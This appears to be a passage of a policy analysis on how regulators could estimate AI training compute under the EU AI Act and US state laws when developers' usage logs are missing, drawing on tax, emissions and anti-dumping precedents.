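The EU's AI Act contains a rebuttable presumption based on training compute, but the presumption does not address missing logs. If a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the law presumes that it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act then classifies the model as posing systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm to health, safety, security or society. The provider, usually the developer that puts the model on the EU market, must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. Parliament and member states amended other parts of the Act in July 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official amended text, keeps the same threshold.

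The presumption is a conclusion about what a model can do, based on its compute figure. That figure has to be proved first, just as the landlord who relied on a posted letter first had to prove that she had posted it. No rule in the Act treats a developer without logs as having passed 10²⁵ FLOP. In the 20-day gap example, the presumption would not help the Commission choose a figure within the possible range.

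### Notifying and contesting

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve their chips well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep tracking the total during and after training. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider estimated it.

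The provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission puts the burden of producing evidence on the provider and asks for arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Test scores, the number of parameters and details of the training data can support the provider's case, but safeguards cannot, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control. The provider has to meet its duties while it waits for an answer. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider is notified, but the Commission can reverse its decision if the provider's information turns out to be misleading.

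"Most advanced" is a moving standard, so the provider of a model just over the threshold may have a good case once the leading models are far ahead of it. The Commission will consider how far the compute exceeds 10²⁵, so even a provider above the threshold has reason to keep good records.

A provider making any of these arguments does not dispute the compute figure itself. A provider that estimates its model's training compute at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP does not notify the Commission. If the Commission suspects that the true figure is higher, the Act does not say who has to prove it. Ordinarily, the party that relies on a presumption must prove the fact that triggers it, so the burden here would fall on the Commission.

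### Whose best judgment

Under the guidelines, providers may use any method to estimate their compute, as long as the result is, in their own "best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. British VAT law uses almost the same phrase, but there the judgment is the tax authority's. The provider is more like Akhtar's accountant, except that HMRC could replace the accountant's estimate with its own.

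The Commission allows the margin because providers may have to estimate before training is complete. The guidelines base the duty to notify on the estimate, not on the top of the range, so a provider whose honest estimate falls between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP does not have to notify, even though its model may have passed the threshold. For example, an estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is within the margin if the true total is 1.04 × 10²⁵.

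The developer with the 20-day gap could assume that its chips ran at the logged rate of 45%, estimate its compute at 9.2 × 10²⁴ and not notify. It would have to document that assumption and the uncertainty. In a tax assessment with a similar gap in the records, the inspector would choose the assumption.

The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will still base its enforcement on them.

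### A default for unknown compute

The guidelines set a default figure for unknown compute in one situation. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Often the company does not know the original figure because the first developer never published it. If the company cannot estimate it either, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ when the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ otherwise.

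Suppose a company spends 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on modifying a systemic-risk model whose developer has kept its compute secret. The limit is then a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so the company becomes a provider with all the resulting duties. If the developer had disclosed a figure of 4 × 10²⁵, the limit would have been about 1.3 × 10²⁵ and the company would have stayed below it.

A model classed as posing systemic risk because of its compute took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the default is the lowest value the real limit could have. The uncertainty therefore counts against the modifier, much as it often counts against a taxpayer without books, although here the missing figure is the original developer's. The default replaces only the limit, and the modifier still estimates its own compute.

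### What goes into the total

The guidelines apply the Commission's general rule, that compute counts if it contributes to the model's capabilities, to particular cases:

| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Writing training text that the developer keeps private, including text it throws away | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merged or started from | Yes |
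| Writing training text that the developer publishes | No |
| Training a "parent" model that the new model learned to imitate | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Research that only taught the staff something | No |

Whether compute counts can depend on what the developer did with the output. The compute used to generate rejected examples counts if the developer trained on the rest of the batch, but not if the experiment failed and the developer discarded all the results. The chips may have done identical work in both cases, so to tell them apart the regulator would need a record of which text went into training as well as a usage log.

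The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever the number format, so a developer cannot discount 8-bit training operations for being less precise.

### What the provider must document

The Act requires providers to keep technical documentation, and Annex XI lists its contents. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that reproduces the Act, these include the computing resources used for training, the training time and the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. The annex requires totals but not the logs behind them, so a provider could delete its usage logs and still have complete documentation.

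The energy figure may not be an independent check on the compute figure. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Energy and resource efficiency* that a provider that does not know its model's energy consumption can estimate it from the compute. The two figures would then agree even if the compute figure was wrong. A regulator that wanted an independent check would need the electricity supplier's bills.

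Providers that release a model free of charge under a free and open-source licence, and make its weights and certain other information public, are exempt from the technical documentation requirement unless the model poses systemic risk. An open developer that claims its compute is below 10²⁵ therefore does not have to document the total that would support its claim.

### Requests and evaluations

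The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may request a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider has complied. That is broad enough to cover usage logs, chip invoices and power bills. But the Commission can send these requests only to the provider, whereas the IRS can also issue a summons for a supplier's records. If the provider doesn't have the information, the article gives the Commission no power to substitute its own estimate.

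If the information is insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* lets it access the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, adds that access may extend to the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The only logs it mentions are records of the Commission's own access, and the Commission may tell the provider to switch that logging off.

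Evaluating a model is more useful for the Act's purpose than for estimating its compute. Tests can show directly whether the model matches the most advanced ones, and a model that does falls into the systemic-risk class whatever its compute. The compute would remain uncertain even with access to the weights.

### Designation

The closest the Act comes to an indirect method is Annex XIII, which lists what the Commission must consider when it decides on its own initiative to designate a model as posing systemic risk. One criterion is training compute, which, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, can be measured in FLOP or indicated by other variables, such as the estimated cost, time or energy consumption of the training. Other criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

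The Commission can therefore use a rough estimate of compute as one of several considerations in its case for designation. Designation produces a legal status rather than a compute figure. It does not depend on fault, which makes it more like a tax assessment than a penalty.

The compute figure matters more on one of the Act's two routes to designation. If the European Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the provider's duties begin only on the day the provider learns of the decision. If the provider should have notified the model and did not, the Commission considers that the duties began when the model met the condition for high-impact capabilities. To show from compute that a provider had been in breach since March, for example, the Commission would need to establish that the total had passed 10²⁵ by then.

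A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation under Annex XIII after six months, but only with new reasons that have arisen since the decision. Old power bills that turn up later might not qualify, even if they show that the compute was lower than the Commission thought. The provider can also ask the EU's courts to annul the decision.

Nothing in these provisions stops the Commission from estimating a developer's compute and using the estimate as evidence, but no rule makes the estimate stand until the developer disproves it.

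### Fines and fault

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any provider with a turnover above €500 million. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, ignored a request for information, gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, or refused access to the model.

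A provider that lost its logs in a storage failure, without carelessness, should therefore escape a fine, while one that wiped them after a request arrived should not. Either way, the decision about the fine does not establish how much compute the model took. Tax law determines the amount owed first and deals with fault separately, but the AI Act has no equivalent step for determining the amount of compute.

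The July regulation gives providers at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but its own investigative steps restart this period, normally up to a limit of ten years. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission can act earlier and keep a model off the market based on a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. This still requires some evidence of a breach, and a gap in the logs might not be enough.

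### Enforcement up to December 2026

The July amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the text of Articles 51, 52, 91 and 101. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), their main effect on the AI Office is to give it wider responsibility for AI systems that a provider builds on its own model.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office assumed companies had already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, and that it sent extra questions to providers of models that do. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic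 for more details about recent safety incidents, including their number, their effects in the EU and the companies' responses. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Neither account mentions a dispute over a compute figure.

Checking such figures would take staff, and the Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They object that the Act's most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. Erben and colleagues had already listed verification among the questions that needed clarifying, and suggested protecting whistleblowers, monitoring large clusters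 and asking companies that rent out chips to confirm how much compute a developer used. The AI Office has since opened a channel for whistleblowers.

### California, New York and Illinois

American state laws set the threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer. It also covers a developer that has begun training and intends to use that much compute, so planning documents could matter as much as logs. Most of the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and tax law already requires them to document their revenue.

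Those developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. If they black out parts of it, they must keep the full version for five years. The law does not require them to keep usage logs and specifies no consequence for missing logs. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, such as a missing framework or an unreported incident. To do so, the attorney general would have to prove that the law applied to the developer.

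New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It describes Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect the same day, as similar. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. If those audits cover compute, an auditor might notice missing logs long before a regulator asked for them. As these summaries describe them, neither law lets the state replace a developer's compute figure with its own.

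Congress had not passed a federal equivalent by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals to set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see compute records while those records still exist.

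## Which features of the tax rule would carry over to compute

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 gives a regulator's compute estimate the force of a best-judgment assessment. A legislature could change this by copying the rule from tax law. Some parts of the rule would work just as well for compute, but others depend on tax being an amount of money.

### Who holds the evidence

The usual reason for making taxpayers disprove an estimate is that they know the facts, and that reason applies at least as strongly to developers. A developer knows which jobs it ran, on which chips and for which model, while a regulator has to obtain this information.

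Another reason for the tax rule is that courts want to encourage businesses to keep records, but this applies only if the law requires those records, as it did for Heyman and Golden. The AI Act does not require usage logs, and until a law does, it would be unfair to hold a gap in them against the developer.

Outsiders' records would be useful for compute too, though less so than in tax, because they seldom show which model the chips were used for. Cloud companies could potentially verify a developer's usage without seeing its secrets, which Erben and colleagues count as an advantage of compute thresholds.

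Outsiders may also have reasons to please the developer. In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) studied a Chinese reform that moved control of air-monitoring stations from local governments to outside firms chosen by the central government. Local governments then began to buy more from the firms monitoring them. Slides on the study (2026) report that a monitoring firm's chance of winning such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After these contracts, the stations reported 6% less fine-particle pollution, although satellite measurements did not change. Cloud companies could face similar pressure, since a leading developer is a very large customer, and Google owns both DeepMind and the cloud business that shares chips with it. A regulator should therefore check a cloud company's figures against a source with less at stake, such as the electricity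 supplier.

Deciding the amount separately from fault is the feature that carries over most easily. A regulator could find that a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP without deciding why the logs are missing, because the AI Act requires intention or negligence only for a fine.

### All or nothing

A tax bill rises and falls with the amount of income. If HMRC overestimates a shop's taxable sales by 2%, the VAT on them is also 2% too high. With a compute threshold, a 2% error can decide whether a developer has all the extra duties or none of them. A model that took 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the EU threshold, and one that took 1.01 × 10²⁵ is above it.

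Tax officials can also compromise, as the officer in *Peppermint Foods* did by choosing a figure halfway between two measurements. A regulator cannot do this when classifying a model, because the model is either in the class or not.

On the other hand, the threshold makes most gaps harmless. If the surviving logs already show 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model is over the EU threshold whatever happened during the gap. If the total would stay below 10²⁵ even with the chips at full speed throughout the gap, the missing logs don't matter either. The regulator needs an estimate only for models between these extremes, and for those it can calculate a break-even rate:

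break-even rate = (threshold − documented compute) ÷ the most the chips could have done in the gap

For the developer with the 20-day gap, this is (10 − 6.15) ÷ 6.84, or about 56%. The regulator therefore only has to decide whether the chips averaged more than 56% utilisation, which is easier than finding the exact total. The developer's task is also easier than a British taxpayer's. Under *Bi-Flex*, the taxpayer must supply the right figure, but the developer would only need to show that its utilisation was below 56%.

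### Benchmarks from a handful of developers

The Federal Fiscal Court doubted the German benchmark tables mainly because the sample behind them was not random. A compute regulator could not draw a useful random sample, because it would have too few models and developers to draw from. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and a few companies make most of those.

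The regulator could avoid the sampling problem by collecting utilisation figures from every developer, but it would have trouble publishing an average. If it published the average for three developers, any two of them could pool their figures and work out the third's. If it kept the average secret, a developer could not check the number used against it. The developers also differ in their chips, software and methods, so an average would be a poor estimate of any one developer's utilisation.

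Tax offices use trade averages partly because they cannot investigate every restaurant closely. A regulator supervising only 20 models could examine each gap individually and rely on the developer's own logs, a method German courts would call an internal comparison.

### Mistakes that money cannot undo

A tax authority that overestimates a bill can repay the money. But if a regulator wrongly classifies a developer, the developer may spend months on tests, security work and incident reports, and may delay a release while its competitors go ahead. Correcting the mistake later ends these duties, but the developer can't recover the lost time.

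An underestimate of compute can be just as hard to reverse. A tax authority that bills too little may be able to bill again, but if an underestimate lets a developer skip the tests and publish a dangerous model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

Since either mistake can do lasting harm, a compute rule would need faster decisions than tax law provides. *Rahman* took almost eight years to reach the Court of Appeal, by which time a model would probably be obsolete. While a dispute is pending, the regulator could impose the duties easiest to reverse, such as preserving records and reporting incidents, and require expensive work only if it has evidence of danger other than the compute estimate.

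### What a fill rate does to incentives

To estimate compute during a gap, the regulator has to assume a utilisation rate, f. The true rate is u. If M is the most the chips could have done in that time, losing the log changes the developer's recorded compute by a predictable amount:

compute that escapes the record = (u − f) × M

Suppose first that a developer's duties rose steadily with its compute, as tax rises with income. A developer would then gain by losing the log whenever u was higher than f, unless a fine outweighed the gain. If the regulator filled every gap at 100%, no developer could gain, because u cannot exceed 100%. But every accidental loss would overstate the developer's total by (1 − u) × M. If a developer's chips really averaged 45%, the regulator would record more than twice the compute it used during the gap.

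Under a threshold, a developer gains from losing the log only if the true total is above the threshold and the filled total is not. In the 20-day example, the true rate would have to be above 56% and the fill rate below 56%.

Suppose the developer's 40 days of logs show an average utilisation of 45%, a day-to-day standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and a busiest day of 58%. The next table compares four fill rates. Its last two columns show the effect on an honest developer, whose chips also averaged 45% during the gap, and on a dishonest one, whose chips averaged 70%. All amounts are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP appears as 10.

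| Fill rate | Recorded total | Excess recorded for the honest developer | Compute the dishonest developer hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own average, 45% | 9.2 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Average plus two standard deviations, 55% | 9.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Recorded peak, 58% | 10.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Full speed, 100% | 13.0 | 3.8 | 0 |

The honest developer's true total is 9.2 and the dishonest one's is 10.9, so a perfect rule would classify only the second. None of the four rates does this, because the regulator sees the same logs in both cases and has to treat the developers alike. The first two rates leave both developers below the threshold, and the last two put both above it. Only further evidence, such as checkpoints or power records, can distinguish them.

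Filling gaps in the logs at the developer's own average rate is accurate when logs fail at random, because the errors cancel out over many gaps. But a developer that chooses when to lose its logs will choose a busy period. Filling gaps at the recorded peak leaves the developer less to gain, though the regulator has to decide what counts as a peak. Chips that run at 80% for an hour may not be able to sustain that for 20 days, so the fairest rate is that of the busiest logged stretch about as long as the gap.

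### Monitors that stop on bad days

American air-quality rules are an example of a regulator filling gaps at the average. State and local governments measure their own air pollution, and counties that break federal limits face expensive restrictions. Each monitor is typically allowed to miss up to 25% of its required readings in a quarter. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ignores the missing days, in effect assuming they were like the others.

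*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether monitors stopped more often when officials expected bad air, using public pollution alerts as evidence of what officials expected. The first case was a monitor on a Jersey City firehouse that had stopped for 13 days in 2013, during traffic jams that officials had deliberately caused by closing lanes to a bridge. Over 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, its sampling rate fell by about a third on alert days. The researchers then tested 1,359 monitors and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

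EPA staff suggested that local agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance before periods of high pollution. The researchers thought this did not fit the data, because the monitors then missed the peaks. Their evidence cannot prove intent at any one station, and most monitors showed no suspicious pattern. But the pattern was more likely in counties that already exceeded the limits, as expected if the motive was to avoid penalties.

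The researchers also used readings from other monitors within 20 miles to estimate some of the missing ones. They estimated that pollution at the suspicious monitors exceeded the level the annual standard allows on 23% of the missing days. For compute, a power meter or a cloud company's records could serve the same purpose as the nearby monitors.

Expected gaps in records can cause problems too. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to study places that sampled their air on a fixed schedule, once every six days, and found that the air was significantly worse on the other days. If developers could announce logging maintenance in advance, they could schedule heavy training for the same hours.

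### Rates that rise with repeated gaps

The EPA treats power plants more strictly. Most fossil-fuel plants must measure their emissions continuously, and when a monitor fails, a federal rule specifies the number that replaces each missing hour. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, gives these steps for sulphur dioxide:

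| Share of hours with valid data | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours just before and after | The same average or the 90th percentile of recent readings, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours just before and after | The same average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
| 80% to 90% | Highest recent reading | Highest recent reading |
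| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could produce | Highest concentration the plant could produce |

Recent readings are those from the last 720 valid hours of operation, or 30 days' worth. The 90th percentile is the level that 90% of those readings are at or below.

An occasional short failure costs a plant almost nothing, while a plant that keeps losing data is assigned the worst possible emissions figure. Plants in emissions trading schemes need a permit for every ton, so they have an incentive to keep gaps to a minimum (EPA, 2021). Between 2015 and 2019, they had valid measurements for 99.4% of operating hours. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that the increasingly harsh figures kept gaps rare, because the EPA had no comparison group of plants under a milder rule. Honest plants probably needed extra permits too, because about 42% of the hours with substituted data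 used the methods most likely to overestimate emissions.

Under these steps, the result for the 20-day gap would depend on the period over which the regulator measured the share of valid data. The developer has logs for 40 of the 60 days of training, or 67%. That is below 80%, so the regulator would fill the gap at full speed and the total would be 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Over a whole year with no other gaps, the developer would have logs for 345 of 365 days, or about 94.5%. The regulator would then fill the gap with the 95th percentile of the developer's recent logs, which could easily be above or below 56%. A law that copied the EPA's steps would need to define the period.

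Rising rates also deter less for compute than for emissions. A power plant needs permits every year, so each gap makes the next one more expensive, but a developer near the threshold may need to lose its logs only once. A compute rule should therefore raise the rate with both the number of gaps and the share of the training run each one covers.

Averaging the hours on either side of a gap also has a weakness, because a developer could slow its chips just before and after the logs disappear. The EPA's rule for nitrogen oxides is harder to manipulate because it fills short gaps at well-monitored plants with the average from hours when the plant was running at a similar load. A compute regulator could similarly use the average from logged hours when the servers drew about the same power as during the gap.

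The EPA's rule also lets a plant use a lower figure in the strictest steps if it can show that its pollution controls were working during a gap. Similarly, a developer with two checkpoints or a convincing power record should be able to replace the default with a calculation.

### Estimates that are meant to be high

European emissions trading comes closer to a best-judgment assessment, because the authority itself estimates a plant's emissions if the plant submits no verified report. The European Commission's *Making conservative estimates for emissions in accordance with Article 70* (2013) advises authorities to choose a figure that is at or above the true one 95% of the time. If they have enough past readings, they can use the average plus two standard deviations, as in the second row of the fill-rate table. They do not need to add a margin when the data exist and the operator only missed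 the deadline. The guidance was written for an earlier version of the regulation.

If there is no usable standard deviation, the guidance suggests that the authority and the operator agree on an expected value and on a maximum that the true value is extremely unlikely to exceed. The authority treats the difference between the two as a 99% margin and converts it to a 95% margin by multiplying it by 1.96/2.58.

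Suppose a compute regulator and the developer with the 20-day gap agree on an expected utilisation of 45% and a maximum of 60%. The method reduces the 15-point difference to 11.4 points, so the regulator fills the gap at 56.4%, which brings the total to 1.001 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold. If they had agreed on a maximum of 59%, the fill rate would have been 55.6% and the total 9.96 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below it. The method works well for emissions, where one percentage point means the operator needs a few more permits. For compute, the same point would decide whether systemic-risk duties apply to the model, and neither side would have a strong reason to choose 60% over 59%.

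### Facts available

Anti-dumping law handles missing records by considering how the company behaved. Governments may charge extra duties on goods that foreign firms export at unfairly low prices, but the exporters hold most of the price and cost data. Under the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, authorities may decide on the basis of the "facts available" if a firm refuses to provide necessary information, fails to provide it within a reasonable time or significantly impedes the investigation. Before the final decision, they must disclose the essential facts to all parties in time for them to defend themselves. The US law published on govinfo has two steps. Officials fill a gap with the facts otherwise available, and they may choose facts that are adverse to the firm only if it failed to cooperate "by not acting to the best of its ability". According to Updegraff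 (2018), in *Striking a Balance Between Necessity and Fairness*, the Department of Commerce picks figures that it considers adverse enough to deter others from withholding data. A compute regulator could likewise use a developer's average after an honest failure and a much higher rate after a refusal to cooperate. This would spare honest developers the higher rate, but it would make the amount depend on fault, which tax law mostly avoids, and it would reward a developer that secretly destroyed its logs and then cooperated fully.

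### How firms respond to an official figure

Even a good estimate may change little if the developer can adjust something else. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied this problem in Ecuador, where the tax authority could compare a company's declared revenue with card sales, purchases reported by its customers and other outside records. In 2009 and 2010, 24% of corporate tax returns declared less revenue than these records showed.

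In 2011 and 2012, the authority sent almost 8,000 emails asking companies for corrected returns, and some companies got more than one. In emails about 2008, it told companies only that it had found more revenue than they declared, but in emails about 2009 and 2010 it also gave its figure. The researchers compared each company's returns before and after the email. All the sales and purchases were in the past, so a company could change only what it reported. Companies that got no email almost never amended their returns, so the emails very likely caused the changes.

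- Most companies did not respond. Only 19% amended their 2008 returns, 11% their 2009 returns and 16% their 2010 returns.
- Companies that raised their revenue did so by about 93 cents for each dollar of the gap when the email gave a figure, and by 36 cents when it did not.
- They also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. The line they changed most often was "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to check.
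- The average company that amended its return added $86,036 of revenue and paid only $1,851 more tax.

The authority collected about $2 million in total. It would have collected around $23 million from the companies that responded if they had accepted its revenue figures and left their costs alone. Honest mistakes are unlikely to explain this, since a company that had forgotten some sales would seldom also find forgotten costs of almost the same size. The comparison between emails with and without a figure is less certain, because the authority sent them in different rounds and changed how it selected companies.

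The low response rate is partly due to weak enforcement. Under Ecuadorian law, the authority could prosecute a company for not amending its return only if it had delivered the notice in person, and some emailed notices never arrived. A regulator dealing with 20 models would not have this difficulty.

The other two results matter more for compute. Outside records in Ecuador covered only part of each company's sales, so the tax authority's figure was a minimum, yet more than a third of the companies that responded to the later emails reported exactly that figure. If a compute regulator announced its estimate first, a developer whose true total was higher might report the estimate instead. The regulator should ask for the developer's own figure and records first, then disclose its estimate before deciding.

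Developers could also offset a higher figure, as the companies did with costs. Suppose cloud invoices show 10 million chip-hours that a developer never accounted for. The developer accepts the invoices but says that 9.6 million of the hours went to abandoned experiments, so only 0.4 million count towards the training total. Abandoned experiments, like administrative costs, leave few records. A regulator could count all unexplained hours towards the model, but this might overstate its compute many times over, because final training is often a small part of a developer's computing. It would be fairer to divide the unexplained hours in the same proportions as the logged ones, unless other evidence shows how the chips were used.

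Newer research mostly concerns electronic invoices and tills that report sales to the tax office, so it is more relevant to better records than to estimates. *When enforcement goes digital* (2026), a brief from the International Growth Centre, reports that electronic sales machines raised VAT revenue by 48% in Ethiopia and digital reporting raised VAT payments by nearly 30% in Pakistan. In Rwanda, electronic invoicing did little by itself but raised payments substantially when officials combined it with audits.

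Some companies still found other ways to evade. *The Panopticon Taxman* (Lees) found that firms reduced their reported sales by 39% after Uganda introduced electronic invoices, probably because they had started to hide sales. Documents for costs don't entirely prevent evasion either. *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) found that 5% of Ecuadorian firms used invoices from fake companies in a given year, and that these invoices made up 14% of those firms' purchases.

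The result was better in China, where Tao and Li's *Does electronic invoicing lead to stronger tax compliance?* found that fully digital invoices raised companies' effective tax rate by 0.91 percentage points and that reported costs shrank more than reported revenue. This is the opposite of what happened in Ecuador, perhaps because China's new invoices made costs as easy to check as sales. For AI developers, this suggests that logs of the compute used for experiments and for serving customers matter almost as much as logs of training.

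### The minimum legal parts

The European Commission could put a method for filling gaps in its guidelines, as it did with the default for unknown compute. But the guidelines do not bind providers, so the duties and presumptions below would need legislation. A workable rule would have at least these parts:

1. A duty to keep logs. The law would say what a log must contain, including the job, the chips, the times, the number format and the model it served, and how long the developer must keep it. Developers with too few chips to come near the threshold should be exempt, since Waseem (2025), in *When Enforcement Goes Digital*, finds that the cost of digital tax reporting falls disproportionately on small firms.
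2. A duty to report gaps promptly, while other evidence still exists. European emissions reports already have to give the cause of each gap, when it started and ended, and the emissions estimated for it.
3. A power to demand records from cloud companies, chip sellers and electricity suppliers, as well as from the developer.
4. A condition for estimating. The regulator could make an estimate only if logs are missing or unreliable and the remaining evidence leaves open which side of the threshold the model is on.
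5. An order of methods, published in advance. Checkpoints would come first, then the developer's own logs from periods of similar power use, and then a default rate that rises with the length and number of gaps. EU emissions law also requires a plant to have a written procedure for gaps and to submit it for approval, according to Better Regulation's *Article 66 Treatment of data gaps for emissions reporting*.
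6. A rebuttable presumption. The regulator would first have to show that the developer had enough working chips during the gap, and disclose its calculation. Its estimate would then stand unless the developer showed that the total was more likely than not below the threshold. The developer would not have to prove an exact figure.
7. A fast appeal to a body that can substitute its own figure, with only the most easily reversible duties in force until it decides.
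8. A separate finding of intention or negligence, which the regulator would have to prove before it could fine anyone for the missing logs.
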